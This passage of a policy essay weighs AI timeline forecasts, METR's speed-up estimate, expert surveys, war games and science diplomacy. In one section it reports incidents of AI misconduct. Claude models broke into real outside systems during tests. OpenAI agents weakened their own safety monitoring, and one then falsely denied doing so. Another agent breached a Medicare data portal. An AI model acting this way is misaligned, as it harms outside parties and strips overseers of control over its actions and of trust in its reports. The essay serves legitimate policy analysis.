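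A more direct test of Erdil's doubt came in November, when METR reported on three months inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

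Outsiders cannot fully check that estimate. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the report, redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, and was about to sell its shares to the public. The redaction may have been sensible, since the details could help competitors, but it means officials have to take METR's word for the estimate. The revised forecasts that followed were also not independent of one another. Several of those collected by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There’s No Time* responded to the same report. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, shifted his forecast further after hearing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on Patel's podcast. A minister who treated each forecast as separate evidence would count some of the evidence several times.

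Experts and superforecasters may also be converging with one another while moving further from the public. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. About three-quarters of the participants changed their rating by no more than one point. The average gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17, but the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. Both surveys came before the autumn's results in mathematics, which may have changed this pattern. If it holds, politicians' advisers could increasingly agree with one another while voters are no more willing to accept the burdens of acting on their advice.

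### The same accidents, different lessons

Accidents ought to persuade people who are unconvinced by theory, and several occurred in 2026. "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though a sceptic can call the incidents human error.

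Both descriptions are accurate, so the incidents do less to resolve the disagreement than one might expect. They are also weaker evidence than the finding the 2023 participants had in mind, because breaking into a server is easier to explain away than an AI system that copies itself to avoid shutdown. In October, OpenAI disclosed a case that came somewhat closer, in which two agents had weakened its safety monitoring and one had then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested "benign" over-persistence as the cause but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation, ABC News reported in "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring" (2026).

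Governments drew different lessons. The commentary on *Qiushi*'s website blamed America's market-led approach. Australia's prime minister called an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare data portal "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor, according to Information Age's "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (2026). OpenAI had taken about three months to tell the Australian government. The US Federal Trade Commission is investigating whether Anthropic and OpenAI broke consumer protection law, according to CBS News's "FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents" (2026). Reuters reported in December that the European Commission plans to formally investigate both companies.

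An official could support every one of these responses while believing that superintelligence is a fantasy. So the accidents are poor evidence that beliefs about loss of control are converging, but fairly good evidence that governments can tighten supervision without that convergence. Something similar happened after the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986. Within five months governments had adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, but Italy later closed its reactors while France kept building them.

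An accident might have to be very large to convince everybody. Chernobyl was terrible, but governments could still negotiate afterwards. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, sceptics would have the proof they had asked for, but it would be too late to use it. Only survivable accidents are useful as warnings, and they are also the easiest to blame on a careless company.

### Scientists as go-betweens

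Scientists can sometimes change a rival government's thinking even without a disaster. The political scientist Emanuel Adler described the best-known case in "The Emergence of Cooperation" (1992). Around 1960 a group of American strategists and scientists worked out a common theory of arms control, and several then advised or joined the Kennedy administration. They shared their ideas with Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, which had brought together scientists from both blocs since 1957, and at smaller private meetings.

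At the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, the engineer Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann made much the same case against missile defences that McNamara later put to Kosygin. Soviet participants were unconvinced, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was not signed until eight years later. The scientists may deserve some of the credit for it, but persuasion that slow would come too late if dangerous AI is only a few years away.

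Unlike today's scientists, Adler's also had the advantage of having largely agreed among themselves before they tried to persuade anyone abroad. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, to provide a shared account of the science of AI risk. About a hundred experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025, with advice from a panel nominated by some thirty countries. Zeng Yi, who later warned about superintelligence in People's Daily, represented China on the panel. The experts recorded that some of them considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it a modest risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe.

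An agreed account of where experts disagree is useful because it stops a government from claiming that science is wholly on its side, but it doesn't tell ministers which experts to believe. The report also lags behind events. The first edition was finished in early December 2024, and Bengio had to add a note about striking results that OpenAI announced later that month. The second edition appeared in February 2026, before the break-ins and the mathematics results.

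The International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists meet, are closer to Pugwash. In Beijing in 2024, the participants proposed red lines for AI development, one of which would forbid systems that substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction. Scientists can agree on that red line without agreeing on when superintelligence will arrive.

### Rehearsing the crisis

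Officials can also experience a crisis in a game. In Intelligence Rising, teams from government, industry and universities play as states and AI companies over several rounds, while facilitators decide what the teams' research and diplomacy achieve. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew on 43 games in "Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics" (2024). They found that races were destabilising, that players often reached international agreements which then proved fragile, and that good outcomes usually required cooperation between teams with strong reasons to compete. These are the facilitators' observations, and they don't measure what players believed before and after playing.

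In RAND's "Day After" exercises, participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had. The exercises follow a format that RAND developed for nuclear crises in the 1990s. Participants play senior national security officials in a future emergency, then return to the present and discuss what the government should have done beforehand. In one scenario they face a wave of cyberattacks without knowing whether a hostile state, terrorists or an AI system acting on its own is responsible. Their response depends heavily on which of these they believe is responsible. An official who thinks AI cannot act on its own will be quicker to suspect China, so scepticism could turn an accident into an international confrontation.

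Games can show officials where their own assumptions lead, but not whether superintelligence is coming, because the designers build its arrival into the scenario. Paul Bracken, who took part in a secret American war game called Proud Prophet in 1983, wrote in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012) that it ended in a nuclear war with half a billion dead, and that officials afterwards abandoned their ideas about limited nuclear strikes. But the actual defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, was involved in the decisions, and none of the players doubted that hydrogen bombs worked. A sceptic about superintelligence can be struck by the players' mistakes in an AI exercise and still think the premise absurd.

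### Evidence that each side would accept

In the 2023 study, sceptics responded most to questions about lethal technologies and about AI systems that seek power in harmful ways, while worried participants responded most to progress in alignment. Evidence that would change one group's views was therefore often irrelevant to the other. Near-term economic effects and many of the usual measures of AI progress did little to distinguish the two groups.

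For sceptics like Erdil, the most informative evidence would be a research speed-up that keeps growing while the supply of computing stays the same. METR's estimate is a step towards that, but a single doubling could level off. People who doubt loss of control would need different evidence, perhaps a model that repeatedly evaded shutdown in correctly configured tests that independent researchers could repeat. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's position may be the hardest to shift. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they count even electricity and the internet as "normal", so a very large economic effect would not refute them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they also warn readers against adopting their view because one new model disappointed, which suggests that one impressive model should not overturn it either.

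Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), who believe in short timelines, consider METR's record of the length of software tasks AI can complete the best single guide to when AI will automate coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, they promised to revise their forecasts in either direction. If the trend flattened for a year, or METR found that Anthropic's speed-up had faded, they should push their dates back. Later dates would not reassure someone who mainly fears losing control of AI, because they only leave more time to solve that problem. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. Reliable methods of control would therefore matter more to him than later dates.

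### Converging on the danger or on the prize

Evidence that AI is powerful may persuade governments that it is worth having before it persuades them that it is dangerous. The order matters because, as in the RAND model, governments that were ready to hold back can start racing if they learn only that the gains from winning are larger than they thought. Restraint can become possible if they learn only that the danger is greater.

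The events of 2026 pushed beliefs in both directions. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is mainly evidence about the prize, since it shows little about whether people can control the system that found it. The break-ins are mainly evidence about the danger. METR's finding is evidence about both, because faster research would give the leader more power and leave its engineers less time to make new systems safe.

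*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that governments increasingly recognise the danger. It cites the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which over 30,000 people signed, and the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which 28 countries signed that November. Yet a year after Bletchley, a congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, and two months later, on his first day in office, Trump abolished the safety review that Biden had introduced. The belief that AGI was worth racing for was also spreading, and an election could quickly undo official concern about the danger.

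Even people who accept both can recommend measures that look like racing. Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, on the current path, a superintelligence capable of overthrowing the American government will exist within a year. He wants laboratories to pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets, because otherwise China could steal the technology and nobody could slow down. A Chinese official who expected superintelligence to bring dominance might see the tighter security and doubt that the pause was real.
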